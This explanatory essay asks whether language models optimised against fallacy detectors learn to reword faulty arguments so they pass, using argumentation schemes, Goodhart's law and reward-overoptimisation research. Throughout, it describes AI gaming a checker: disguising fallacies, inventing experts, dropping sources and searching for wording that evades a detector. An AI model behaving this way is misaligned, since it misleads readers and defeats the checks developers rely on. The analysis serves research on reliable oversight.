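# Rewording arguments to pass fallacy detectors instead of repairing them

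## What a fallacy detector checks, and how rewording differs from repair

A fallacy is a bad argument that looks like a good one. Philosophers have catalogued fallacies since Aristotle, and over roughly the past decade computer scientists have built programs that look for them in online comments, political debates and news articles. These programs, called fallacy detectors, judge whether a text contains a fallacy and often name the type. *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2023) mentions disinformation detection and critical-thinking tools as possible uses. A developer could also run a detector on a language model's writing, and train or instruct the model to produce text that the detector does not flag.

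A model under that kind of pressure can repair its faulty arguments, or it can change the words that set off the detector and leave the reasoning as it was. Either may improve the detector's score by the same amount, so the score alone cannot show which happened. No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a fallacy detector and then checked by some other means whether the reasoning got better, so most of the evidence on the question is indirect.

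### Schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton's account of fallacies makes the difference between repairing and disguising an argument fairly precise. It starts from argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday inference. *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (Walton, 2010) describes the scheme for expert opinion, which is roughly that if an expert in some field asserts a claim that belongs to the field, the claim is plausibly true. The pattern is defeasible, meaning that the conclusion holds only until something defeats it. Experts are often wrong, but people have to rely on them every day.

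Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are checks that an argument of that pattern must pass. The scheme for expert opinion has six: How credible is the person as an expert? Is the claim in the person's field? What exactly did the person assert? Is the person trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does the assertion rest on evidence? The burden of proof differs among them. If someone asks whether the source is an expert, the argument fails unless the arguer has an answer. A challenger who attacks the source's honesty or claims that other experts disagree must first give some evidence.

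On this account, a fallacy has the form of a legitimate scheme but fails one of its critical questions. According to Walton, people fall for fallacies because they use a shortcut, such as "an expert said it, so it is true", which usually works but skips the remaining conditions. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote a pair of examples that show how little may separate a good instance of a scheme from a bad one. In the good one, a professor of virology says that viruses can spread by sneezing. In the bad one, Stephen Hawking, a physicist, says that AI could end the human race. The two arguments match line by line, so a reader has to know something about Hawking to tell them apart.

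Walton lists twelve major fallacies that schemes can analyse, including the slippery slope, the personal attack and the false analogy. Others, such as equivocation (a word that shifts its meaning midway) and begging the question, fit no particular scheme, so a repair has to meet some other test. For equivocation, the test could be that the word keeps one meaning throughout. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a collection of texts for testing detectors, defines a fallacy more strictly, as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this would make the virologist example a fallacy too, since a professor can be mistaken. But *MAFALDA*'s entry for "appeal to authority" covers only authorities whose relevant expertise is missing or questionable, so the two definitions mostly give the same verdicts on arguments from authority.

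Repairing an argument means revising it so that it satisfies the critical question it failed, or so that its conclusion goes no further than its premises support. Rewording changes how the argument is expressed but leaves the faulty inference in place.

### Two jobs, two designs, two kinds of error

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, distinguish detection, which is deciding whether an argument is fallacious at all, from classification, which is naming the fallacy. A program could classify well but detect poorly. For example, it could label every argument that relies on somebody's word an "appeal to authority" without being able to tell the virologist from the physicist. Some early work tested only classification. Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Fallacy Detection*, collected 2,449 examples of thirteen fallacy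 types, largely from student quiz websites, but included no sound arguments, so a model tested on that collection never has to decide whether an argument is fallacious.

Most detectors follow one of two designs. The first is a fine-tuned classifier, a language model that has already learned from general text and is trained further on arguments that people have labelled. Singh and colleagues trained one on comments about news articles, using eight fallacy types and "none" as labels. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence compared this one-step approach with a cascade, in which one classifier separates fallacies from sound reasoning and a second identifies the type of fallacy.

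The other design gives a general-purpose language model the text and an instruction, with no extra training. The main prompt that Singh and colleagues used lists the same eight types and tells the model to reply with only the label, or "none" if there is no fallacy. A second version asks only for a yes or a no. Neither the prompts nor the classifier's set-up includes a step for checking who the source is and what that person knows. The model may take such facts into account, but the label does not show whether it did. A detector could work through the critical questions explicitly, and Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence have since proposed one built around them, though it requires extra annotated data and a second model.

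A fallacy detector can flag a sound argument (a false positive) or pass a fallacious one (a false negative). When a writer wants to avoid flags, a false negative lets a reworded fallacy through, and a false positive gives the writer a reason to change an argument that needed no change.

Both terms assume that someone knows the right answer, but people often disagree about it. Helwe and colleagues asked four people to mark the fallacies in twenty texts and compared the results with their own labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious marks. The average was 0.749 for spotting fallacious passages and only 0.186 for naming the exact type. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in background knowledge. One person may read a warning to use disinfectant or catch Covid-19 as sensible advice, while another who believes the virus does not spread through contaminated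 surfaces may read it as an appeal to fear. Helwe and colleagues warn against flagging any text as fallacious based on a model's output without a manual check.

### One argument in four versions

Singh and colleagues illustrate the expert-opinion scheme with a climate argument. It passes the critical questions when it cites a named climatologist but fails the first when it cites a talk-show host. They do not write the argument out, but a version with one rewording and two repairs might look like this.

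| Version | Text | Is the source an expert on climate? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Summers here will keep getting drier as the planet warms. The host of my favourite talk show says so." | No |
| Reworded | "Summers here will keep getting drier as the planet warms, as one of the country's most respected broadcasters has explained." | No, it is the same person |
| Repaired with a qualified source | "Summers here will keep getting drier as the planet warms. A climatologist who studies rainfall in this region says so." | Yes |
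| Repaired with a weaker conclusion | "The host of my favourite talk show says summers here will keep getting drier as the planet warms. It would be worth finding out whether climatologists agree." | No, but the conclusion no longer depends on it |

The reworded version drops "talk show" and changes "says so" to "has explained", which makes the tone more sober. But the reader still has only the host's word for a claim about rainfall, and the answer to the expertise question is the same as before. The rewording has changed possible surface cues, which are features of wording or form that correlate with a detector's label without making the argument good or bad. If a detector has learned to associate the phrase "says so" with appeals to authority, the reworded version might get past it. The version that cites the climatologist keeps the phrase, so the same detector could flag it even though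 the argument has been repaired.

Citing the climatologist changes the answer to more than one critical question. She is an expert, the claim lies within her field, and her work on local rainfall gives some reason to think her claim is based on evidence. The questions about her trustworthiness and about whether other experts agree remain open, as always, but on Walton's account they do not defeat the argument until somebody brings evidence.

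The repair works only if the climatologist exists and said what the argument attributes to her. A language model can invent a climatologist as easily as it can swap a synonym, and the resulting text would have exactly the form of a repair, but with no real expert behind the claim. Something similar happens if the model keeps the host and calls him a "climate expert". Walton discusses a close parallel, a film star who vouches for a skin cream, and points out that when an argument explicitly includes the premise that its source is an expert, and she is not, the fault may count as a false premise rather than a fallacy. A model's revision can therefore replace a fallacy, in the technical sense, with a falsehood, which doesn't help the reader. Checking the inference alone would not catch this, so someone has to look up the source.

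The last version in the table still cites the talk-show host but no longer makes the claim. The host's remark is poor evidence about rainfall but a good reason to check. Argumentation schemes allow this kind of repair. One critical question for personal attacks, as Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence list them, is whether the conclusion rejects the opponent's argument outright or only gives it less weight. Singh and colleagues were stricter when they wrote sound counterparts to fallacies. They required the same conclusion as the original, and for hasty generalisations they ruled out simply adding "might" or "could". This suited their aim of pairing each fallacy with a freshly worded sound argument that had the same scheme and topic and a similar length and tone. A writer doesn't have to keep the original conclusion, and weakening a claim one cannot support is often the most honest revision.

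### Hedges, deletions and unnecessary fixes

Many hedges don't weaken the claim an argument relies on. In the argument "It could well be that summers here will keep getting drier, as a respected broadcaster has explained, so the council should start building a reservoir," the first clause sounds cautious. But the recommendation still needs the strong claim that summers will keep getting drier, and the only support for that claim is still the broadcaster. A useful check is to ignore the cautious words and look at what the hedged conclusion is used to justify.

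Probability offers a more exact way to put it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a line of work by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who treat the strength of an argument as a matter of degree and measure it with Bayes' theorem. Let C be the claim about summers and S the fact that a given source asserts it. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\neg C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \neg C)}$$

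Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and the host would assert the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false, since he mostly repeats what he hears. The last fraction is then 1.2, and the reader should move to about 55%. If the figures for a climatologist were 0.9 and 0.1, the fraction would be 9 and the reader should move to 90%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, but they show how much a hedge has to weaken the claim. The host's word supports "slightly more likely than not", so "very probably" is still an overclaim, even though it is weaker than the original "will".

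Deletion is harder to classify. A model could drop the host and write only, "Summers here will keep getting drier as the planet warms." On the definitions that Helwe and colleagues use, a text with no argument contains no fallacy, so a detector that passes the sentence makes no mistake. But the reader is worse off, because the claim remains and the text no longer shows how weak its basis was. This is not a repair, because a bare assertion answers no critical question and has no premises to support it. Whether it counts as rewording depends on the context. If an earlier paragraph has already quoted the host, the reader will supply the host's statement as an implicit premise, and the faulty inference survives. If nothing nearby supplies that premise, the text no longer contains an argument, and an evaluator would do better to count the unsupported assertion as a separate outcome than as a repair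 or a rewording. Deletion can also be harmless. If the text also cites thirty years of rainfall records that support the claim by themselves, deleting the host removes a bad reason and leaves a good argument.

Singh and colleagues found that detectors flag many sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy, and the climatologist version is that kind of argument. If a detector flags it and the model changes "says so" to "has found", the inference is still sound and the rewording is harmless. Counting such cases would overstate the problem, so an evaluator has to establish first that the original argument failed a critical question. Responding to a false positive can still do harm, however. A model that learned to avoid flags by leaving out its sources would remove the information that lets a reader ask the expertise question.

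### How a verdict influences a writer

A detector's verdict can influence a writer, human or machine, by three routes, and they differ in what the verdict changes.

With feedback, the writer sees the verdict on a draft and revises. A verdict of "fallacious" alone gives little direction. The more specific label "appeal to authority" shows the writer where to look, which helps equally with finding a better source and with describing the old one less conspicuously. When the writer is a language model, feedback doesn't change its parameters, so the effect ends with the conversation unless somebody stores the feedback.

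Selection requires no revision. A model writes several drafts, perhaps eight, which differ by chance. One may say "talk-show host", another "broadcaster", and a third may cite a climatologist. A script then keeps the draft that the detector rates least fallacious, and that is the one a reader sees.

When the detector's verdict serves as a reward, the detector scores the model's text and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. This also affects the model's later writing, including text that no detector examines. Over many rounds, the optimisation pressure, or how strongly the process favours high-scoring text, can become much greater than in a single revision. This is where people usually worry about the Goodhart effect, in which a measure tracks its goal less well once somebody optimises the measure.

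None of these routes requires an intention to deceive. Selection is the clearest case, because a script that keeps the draft with "broadcaster" in it produces a reworded fallacy that no one intended, from a model that may have had no information about the detector. Training can do the same, because it strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of the reason. Theorists of fallacy have long allowed for this in people. According to the chapter *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, a fallacy is characteristically deceptive, but the person who uses it need not intend to deceive anyone. Walton distinguishes an error of reasoning, which fails some requirement of a scheme, from a tactic for getting the better of an opponent unfairly. His usage has varied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his 1995 book reserved "fallacy" for intentional deception and called the unintended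 cases blunders. On that usage, a model that rewords its arguments by accident commits a blunder. The argument is still faulty, because the talk-show host is not a climatologist, and it misleads a reader who trusts it just as a deliberate fallacy would.

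## Why optimising against a detector can favour rewording

People care about a detector's score because it stands in for the quality of the arguments, which is harder to measure. Such stand-ins often become unreliable when people optimise for them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

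Text that gets a good score from a fallacy detector (one that indicates little sign of a fallacy) tends to contain fewer fallacies. This link may be reliable enough when the writers had no detector in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways such a link can fail, and all four can affect a fallacy score.

### Four ways the score and the goal come apart

The mildest is regressional Goodhart. Suppose the score M is the argument's real quality G plus an error Z that has nothing to do with quality. High-scoring drafts then tend to be better than average and also luckier than average, so their quality falls short of what the score suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the shortfall for normally distributed quality and error. With both averages set to zero, the expected quality of a draft with score m is

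$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If lucky wording accounts for half the variance in scores, a draft that scores two points above average is only about one point better. Quality still rises with the score, so optimising for the score is less effective than it appears but not harmful. This depends on how the errors are distributed, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough (a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of the goal), the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A detector would have this problem if a few odd phrasings earned enormous scores regardless of the argument.

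Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation produces text unlike anything in the detector's training data. In ordinary online comments, phrases such as "the evidence suggests" may well accompany careful reasoning, and a detector can learn to rely on them. A model optimised against the detector might put one in every sentence, and the phrases would then no longer indicate careful reasoning. A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has the same structure. A generator has three possible outputs, and the worst appears only 2% of the time but gets the highest score. Score and quality are still positively correlated across the generator's normal output, so a check made before optimisation would not reveal the problem.

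Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on a measure without acting on what normally produces it. The plainest example in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them, without teaching the students anything. Rewording is mostly a case of causal Goodhart. Writers who have checked their sources tend to attribute claims precisely, but a writer can add a precise attribution without checking the source. Changing "says so" to "has explained" after the talk-show host's name similarly improves the fallacy score without repairing the argument.

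The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly apocryphal story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. A language model would be such an agent if it could work out what the detector responds to and deliberately searched for wording that passes. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not extend to stronger models. However, even a simple filter can lead to rewording without any strategy.

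### Selecting among a hundred drafts

As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 drafts on the same topic, 50 sound and 50 fallacious. Of the fallacious drafts, 40 contain wording that the detector has learned to associate with fallacies, and 10 do not.

| Drafts | Number written | Share the detector flags | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 15% | 42.5 |
| Fallacious, with tell-tale wording | 40 | 90% | 4 |
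| Fallacious, without it | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 54.5 |

On average, 54.5 drafts pass, of which 12 are fallacious. That is 22%, down from 50% before filtering, so a reader who sees only the passing drafts is much better off. But 8 of the 12 fallacies (67%) lack tell-tale wording, compared with 20% of the fallacies before filtering. Fallacies of this kind also make up a larger share of all drafts, rising from 10% of what the model wrote to 15% of what the reader sees.

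Anyone who compared the fallacies before and after filtering would think that the writer had learned to avoid certain phrases, even though nobody rewrote anything. A developer who judged the result with the same detector would count no fallacies, because every remaining draft has already passed it.

### What repeated training adds

Now suppose the developer trains the model to imitate the drafts that passed, has it write another hundred, and filters again. If the imitation is perfect, each group's share changes in proportion to its pass rate. After t rounds, the sound drafts, the marked fallacies (those with tell-tale wording) and the unmarked ones stand in the ratio

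$$50 \times 0.85^t \;:\; 40 \times 0.10^t \;:\; 10 \times 0.80^t$$

Two rounds remove nearly all the marked fallacies. The unmarked ones decline very slowly because the detector passes them almost as often as it passes sound drafts (80% versus 85%). If it flagged 30% of the sound drafts instead of 15%, with everything else unchanged, it would pass unmarked fallacies more often than sound drafts.

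| Rounds of filtering and imitation | Fallacious share if the detector flags 15% of sound drafts | Fallacious share if it flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 22% | 26% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 5 | 13% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% |
| 20 | 6% | 74% |

With the higher rate, the first two rounds look successful, but then the fallacies return without their tell-tale wording. These unmarked fallacies eventually predominate whenever the detector flags them less often than it flags sound arguments, even if it catches more of the marked ones.

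Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a more realistic training method called GRPO, in which a model answers the same prompt several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. They treat training as a kind of natural selection among types of answer. If p is the share of faulty answers, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

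Here η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of good answers that the checker passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. Bad answers disappear during training when J is positive and come to dominate when J is negative. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial checking errors and saw the predicted switch at J = 0.

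Even a mediocre fallacy detector should have a positive J at first, but J depends on the mix of fallacies and can turn negative as that mix changes. In the example with the 30% rate, the detector initially passes 70% of the sound drafts and 24% of the fallacious ones, so J is 0.46. Once the marked fallacies have gone, it passes 80% of the fallacies that remain, and J falls to −0.10. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. A developer who measured the detector's accuracy only before training would miss this change.

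Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of automatic checkers, mainly for mathematics and code, and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as a keyword, and a model can learn to exploit those. (Gupta and Joshi call a wrong answer that gets through a false positive. For a fallacy detector, the same mistake is a false negative.)

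In a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, the checker for some arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A loophole that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it offered too little advantage. Phrases that reliably hide a fallacy from a detector would be loopholes of the same kind, though arguments, unlike arithmetic problems, often have no clear right answer.

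Repeated training also reaches text that selection would rarely find. Gao and colleagues note that picking the best of several drafts searches close to the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended. A phrasing that the model used only once in a thousand drafts at first can therefore become common. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, however, training cannot strengthen a type of answer that the model never produces, whether it is a repair or a disguise.

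### Flags on sound arguments

The two columns of the last table differ only in how often the detector flags sound drafts, so false positives can affect what the model learns as well as annoy writers. A sound argument has no fault to repair, so if the detector flags one version of it and passes another, the difference in reward cannot reflect a difference in soundness. The model can learn only to change the wording or to avoid a legitimate form of argument. It might happen to add a second good source, which would do no harm, but the flag gave it no reason to.

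This holds only for false positives that follow a pattern. If a detector flagged 15% of sound arguments at random, those flags would only add noise to the model's training. Fallacy detectors' false positives probably aren't random. Singh and colleagues argue that a classifier which flags the sound counterpart of a fallacy is responding to the surface features of the argument scheme, and a model can learn to avoid those features. They also point out that an average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate on the arguments that most resemble fallacies, because most sound arguments are easy to recognise.

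Suppose half of a model's sound drafts cite an expert and half cite data, and the detector flags 25% of the first group and 5% of the second. The average is still 15%. After ten rounds of filtering out flagged drafts and training the model to imitate the rest, the drafts that cite experts fall from half of the sound drafts to about 9%. The model now rarely uses a sound way to argue, and its scores would not reveal the change. Finding out how large such differences are requires testing real detectors.

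The problem also gets worse as the model improves. In the original hundred drafts, the detector raises 45.5 flags on average, of which 7.5 (16%) fall on sound arguments. If the model improves until 90 drafts are sound, 8 are marked fallacies and 2 are unmarked fallacies, the same detector raises about 21 flags, of which 13.5 (64%) fall on sound arguments. Most of the remaining training pressure is then on wording or the choice of scheme, so a developer who kept training to remove the last flags would mainly be fitting the model to the detector's mistakes.

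A milder version of this problem occurs in mathematics. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rigid matching rules often mark valid answers as wrong, which deprives the model of useful feedback. The harm is milder because a model that learns to write "1/2" instead of "0.5" still gives the same answer, whereas one that learns not to cite experts leaves out evidence that readers could use.

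### How far a model can push a score

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and then falls under optimisation, although they did not study fallacies. They worked with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers. A fallacy detector would correspond to the proxy, and a careful reader who checks the inferences would correspond to the gold model.

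They expressed the amount of optimisation as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed two curves, one for picking the best of n drafts and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

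The constants α and β differ between selection and reinforcement learning. Roughly, α measures how much the gold score gains at first, and β measures how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The best place to stop is where the gold score peaks, at d = α/2β for selection and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Under selection, the gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Choosing the best of n drafts gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight drafts and about 10 for 60,000.

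Gao and colleagues attributed the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, and found that β shrank as the proxy models got larger. More preference data also helped, but they found no clean formula for the effect. They also calculated that collecting fresh judgments and retraining the proxy k times during optimisation would raise the final score by βd log k, assuming the constants stayed the same each time. In this calculation, retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the problem. By analogy, a developer could retrain a fallacy detector on the model's latest drafts, with new human labels, so that it learned to recognise fallacies hidden by new wording.

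*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, an obvious surface cue, did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Stopping a fallacy detector from relying on one suspicious phrase is therefore unlikely to fix it.

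Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing much more divergence than log M adds little and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, a developer has to square the amount of data to double the divergence that it supports. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and got a close fit, but they selected and reweighted drafts from a fixed model and left actual training for future work. Their gold standard was again a reward model, so nobody should read a safe amount of training for a fallacy detector off any of these curves.

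### When theory predicts repair

By the same reasoning, optimisation should favour repair over rewording under some conditions, most obviously when the detector passes well-disguised fallacies less often than sound arguments. The comparison has to use disguised fallacies, because a detector that catches most fallacies with telltale wording may still miss those without it.

It is less clear whether missed fallacies do more damage than false alarms when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, accepting bad answers did more damage than rejecting good ones at the same J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately, also on code, and concluded that its results did not establish that either error is worse in general.

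A separate reward for correctness can make up for the fallacies a detector misses. Suppose sound drafts pass the detector 70% of the time and unmarked fallacies pass 80% of the time, while a second check passes 90% of the sound drafts and 60% of the unmarked fallacies. If the second check has weight w relative to the detector, the average reward is 0.70 + 0.90w for sound drafts and 0.80 + 0.60w for unmarked fallacies, so sound drafts score higher once w exceeds one third. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough to catch what the detector misses, because the talk-show host may be right about the summers and his word would still be a poor reason to believe the claim. The second check has to assess the inference or the sources.

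Repair also has to be easy to learn compared with rewording. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to suit a classifier, such as job applicants who know that an employer counts contributions to open-source software. A change is gaming if it raises only the score, and improvement if it also raises the applicant's skill. Applicants in their model weigh the benefit of a better score against the effort each change takes, and that effort determines whether they game or improve.

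In one of their more hopeful examples, the classifier looks only at a symptom of quality, which has no effect on quality itself, but people still improve because changing the cause and the symptom together takes less effort than faking the symptom alone. A fallacy detector that reads only tone could work in the same way if a model's easiest route to a sober tone were to find real evidence and report it. The analogy is loose because a trained model doesn't weigh effort as an applicant does. For a model, the equivalent of effort is something like how much training a change requires.

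On that reading, rewording usually takes little effort. The model only has to change a few words, whereas citing a climatologist requires it to find one and report her accurately. But weakening the conclusion also repairs the argument without new facts, and may be nearly as easy, though it can lose reward if another part of the reward favours confident answers. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement requires knowledge of what causes the quality in question. For arguments, Walton's critical questions supply some of that knowledge, so a detector that checked the answers to them would be harder to pass by rewording alone.

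The last condition is a limit on drift from a starting model that already argues soundly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives the standard formula, in which training with a drift penalty of strength λ multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the output's reward. Suppose the starting model produces one reworded fallacy for every 50 repaired arguments, and the detector mistakenly gives the rewording 0.1 more reward. With λ = 0.05, the trained model produces about 7 rewordings for every 50 repairs. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.02 makes rewordings outnumber repairs by about three to one. The penalty doesn't protect against disguised fallacies if the starting model already produces many of them, because it keeps the trained model close to that behaviour.

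In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given KL distance. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, add that such penalties can fail completely when extreme errors in the reward are common, although the reward models they examined did not appear to have that problem. A yes-or-no verdict has no extreme values, so their warning applies mainly to detectors that give unbounded scores. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which studies lies rather than fallacies, reports that training with a detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

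A developer can't predict from theory whether a given model will learn to reword or to repair first. Suppose that when a model revises a flagged fallacy, it rewords 5% of the time, repairs 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the fault and its wording alone. Suppose also that rewordings pass the detector 80% of the time and repairs 85%. If the model is repeatedly trained to imitate the revisions that pass, repairs overtake rewordings only in the 27th round, and a developer who stops after ten will have a model that mostly rewords. If the two passed equally often, Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that training would settle on whichever was more common at the start. These starting frequencies depend on the model and how the developer prompts it, and can't be derived from Goodhart's law, but the developer can estimate them by sampling revisions before training.

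## What tests show about the cues detectors use

Whether a reworded fallacy gets past a detector depends on what the detector responds to. Researchers have mostly studied this by giving detectors sound arguments that closely resemble fallacies. If a detector flags both the fallacy and the sound argument, it is probably responding to something they share rather than the flaw in the reasoning. These tests show a lot about false positives, but much less about how often reworded fallacies escape detection.

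### Fourteen hand-built arguments

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They wrote one sound and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes, including the pair about the virologist and Stephen Hawking. In another pair, the sound argument is that because Steve has cheated on several exams, we should doubt his claim that someone else copied from him in the latest one. The fallacious argument is that because a chief executive has a drink-driving conviction from college, we should doubt his or her sales report.

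They compared RoBERTa, a small language model they had fine-tuned on passages from Reddit and US presidential debates, with GPT-4 given a short instruction. When the detectors had to choose only between "fallacy" and "none", RoBERTa did much better on unseen passages from the same sources, with an F1 score of 79.6 against 51.1. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed fallacies and false alarms.) GPT-4 did better on the hand-built arguments. RoBERTa told the sound argument from the fallacious one in only one of the seven pairs, the one about Steve and the executive, and it flagged both arguments in five others. GPT-4 got five pairs right and flagged both arguments in the remaining two, which were the personal attacks.

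A developer who had only the standard test scores would therefore have chosen the detector that did far worse on these pairs. But fourteen arguments are too few to give reliable rates, and the two arguments in a pair don't share a topic. One argument from popular opinion concludes that humans are warming the climate, while its partner concludes that the Earth may be flat. A detector could get that pair right by judging the conclusions and ignoring the reasoning.

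GPT-4 did worse when it had to choose among four fallacy types and "none", and it told the arguments apart in only two pairs. It called the climate argument, which cites the majority of climate scientists, an appeal to authority. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence attribute this to the word "scientist", but they did not test the same argument without it.

### Holding everything but the scheme constant

Singh and colleagues ran a much larger test that deals with the problem of topic. They started from a weakness in the collections that researchers use to train and test detectors. Two annotators examined 183 texts labelled "none" from four of these collections and found only three sound arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacy types. Most of the other texts used unrelated schemes or weren't arguments at all, so a low false-positive rate on them is little evidence that a detector can tell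 a fallacy from a sound argument with the same scheme.

Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the missing arguments. Their main source of fallacies was CoCoLoFa, the collection of news comments they had used to fine-tune their classifier. For each fallacy, the model wrote two sound arguments on the same topic, similar in length and tone. The matched argument uses the fallacy's own scheme correctly, and the wrong-scheme argument uses a different scheme. In the example of the talk-show host and the dry summers, a matched argument could cite a climatologist, and a wrong-scheme argument could generalise from thirty years of rainfall records. After a second language model, DeepSeek, screened the results, the researchers released the remaining 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments as Scheme Foils.

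The classifier flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own "none" texts but 58.9% of the matched arguments. The generator wrote each argument from scratch, so leftover phrases from the original fallacies can't explain the difference. A mismatch between training and test data doesn't seem to explain it either, because the rate also rose, from 5.7% to 62.0%, when Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit comments and tested it on Reddit material.

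The matched arguments received the original fallacy's label 40.9 percentage points more often than the wrong-scheme arguments, which came from the same generator under similar constraints. If the increase had occurred because machine-written arguments were more polished than online comments, or harder to classify, both kinds should have received the label about equally often.

The classifier flagged even more of the wrong-scheme arguments (93.5%), but it gave them different labels. It chose the label for the scheme they used 85.9% of the time and the original fallacy's label only 0.4% of the time. In the example, it would call the climatologist argument an appeal to authority and the rainfall argument a hasty generalisation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly.

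The experiment does not show how the classifier recognises a scheme. The instructions for the wrong-scheme arguments required the generator to avoid both the reasoning and the characteristic language of the original fallacy, so the two kinds of argument also differ in vocabulary. An argument from tradition tends to contain words like "always", and the classifier may depend on them. Singh and colleagues suspect that the word "natural" may be a similar cue in appeals to nature, where the effect was weakest in every detector they tested.

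A writer can get past a detector that depends on typical words by using synonyms. A detector that recognises the pattern in any wording would flag the argument whether it cited the talk-show host, the "respected broadcaster" or the climatologist. To get past that detector, the writer would have to hide that the argument relies on somebody's word, or switch to another kind of argument.

Three volunteers checked a sample of 72 matched arguments generated for the tests and judged 67 to be sound. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 confirmed arguments from the CoCoLoFa set (56.6%), so faulty generation explains very little of the result. A smaller share of the sampled wrong-scheme arguments was confirmed as sound (31 of 40), so some of the flags on them were correct. This doesn't undermine the comparison of labels, because it is still a mistake to label a poor generalisation about rainfall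 as an appeal to authority.

Singh and colleagues also found 13 matched sound arguments written by people. The classifier flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the eight schemes. Thirteen is too few for a precise rate (the 95% interval runs from 29% to 77%), but the generator can't have caused the difference. If the difference is real, these false positives follow a pattern, and a model could learn from them to avoid sound ways of arguing.

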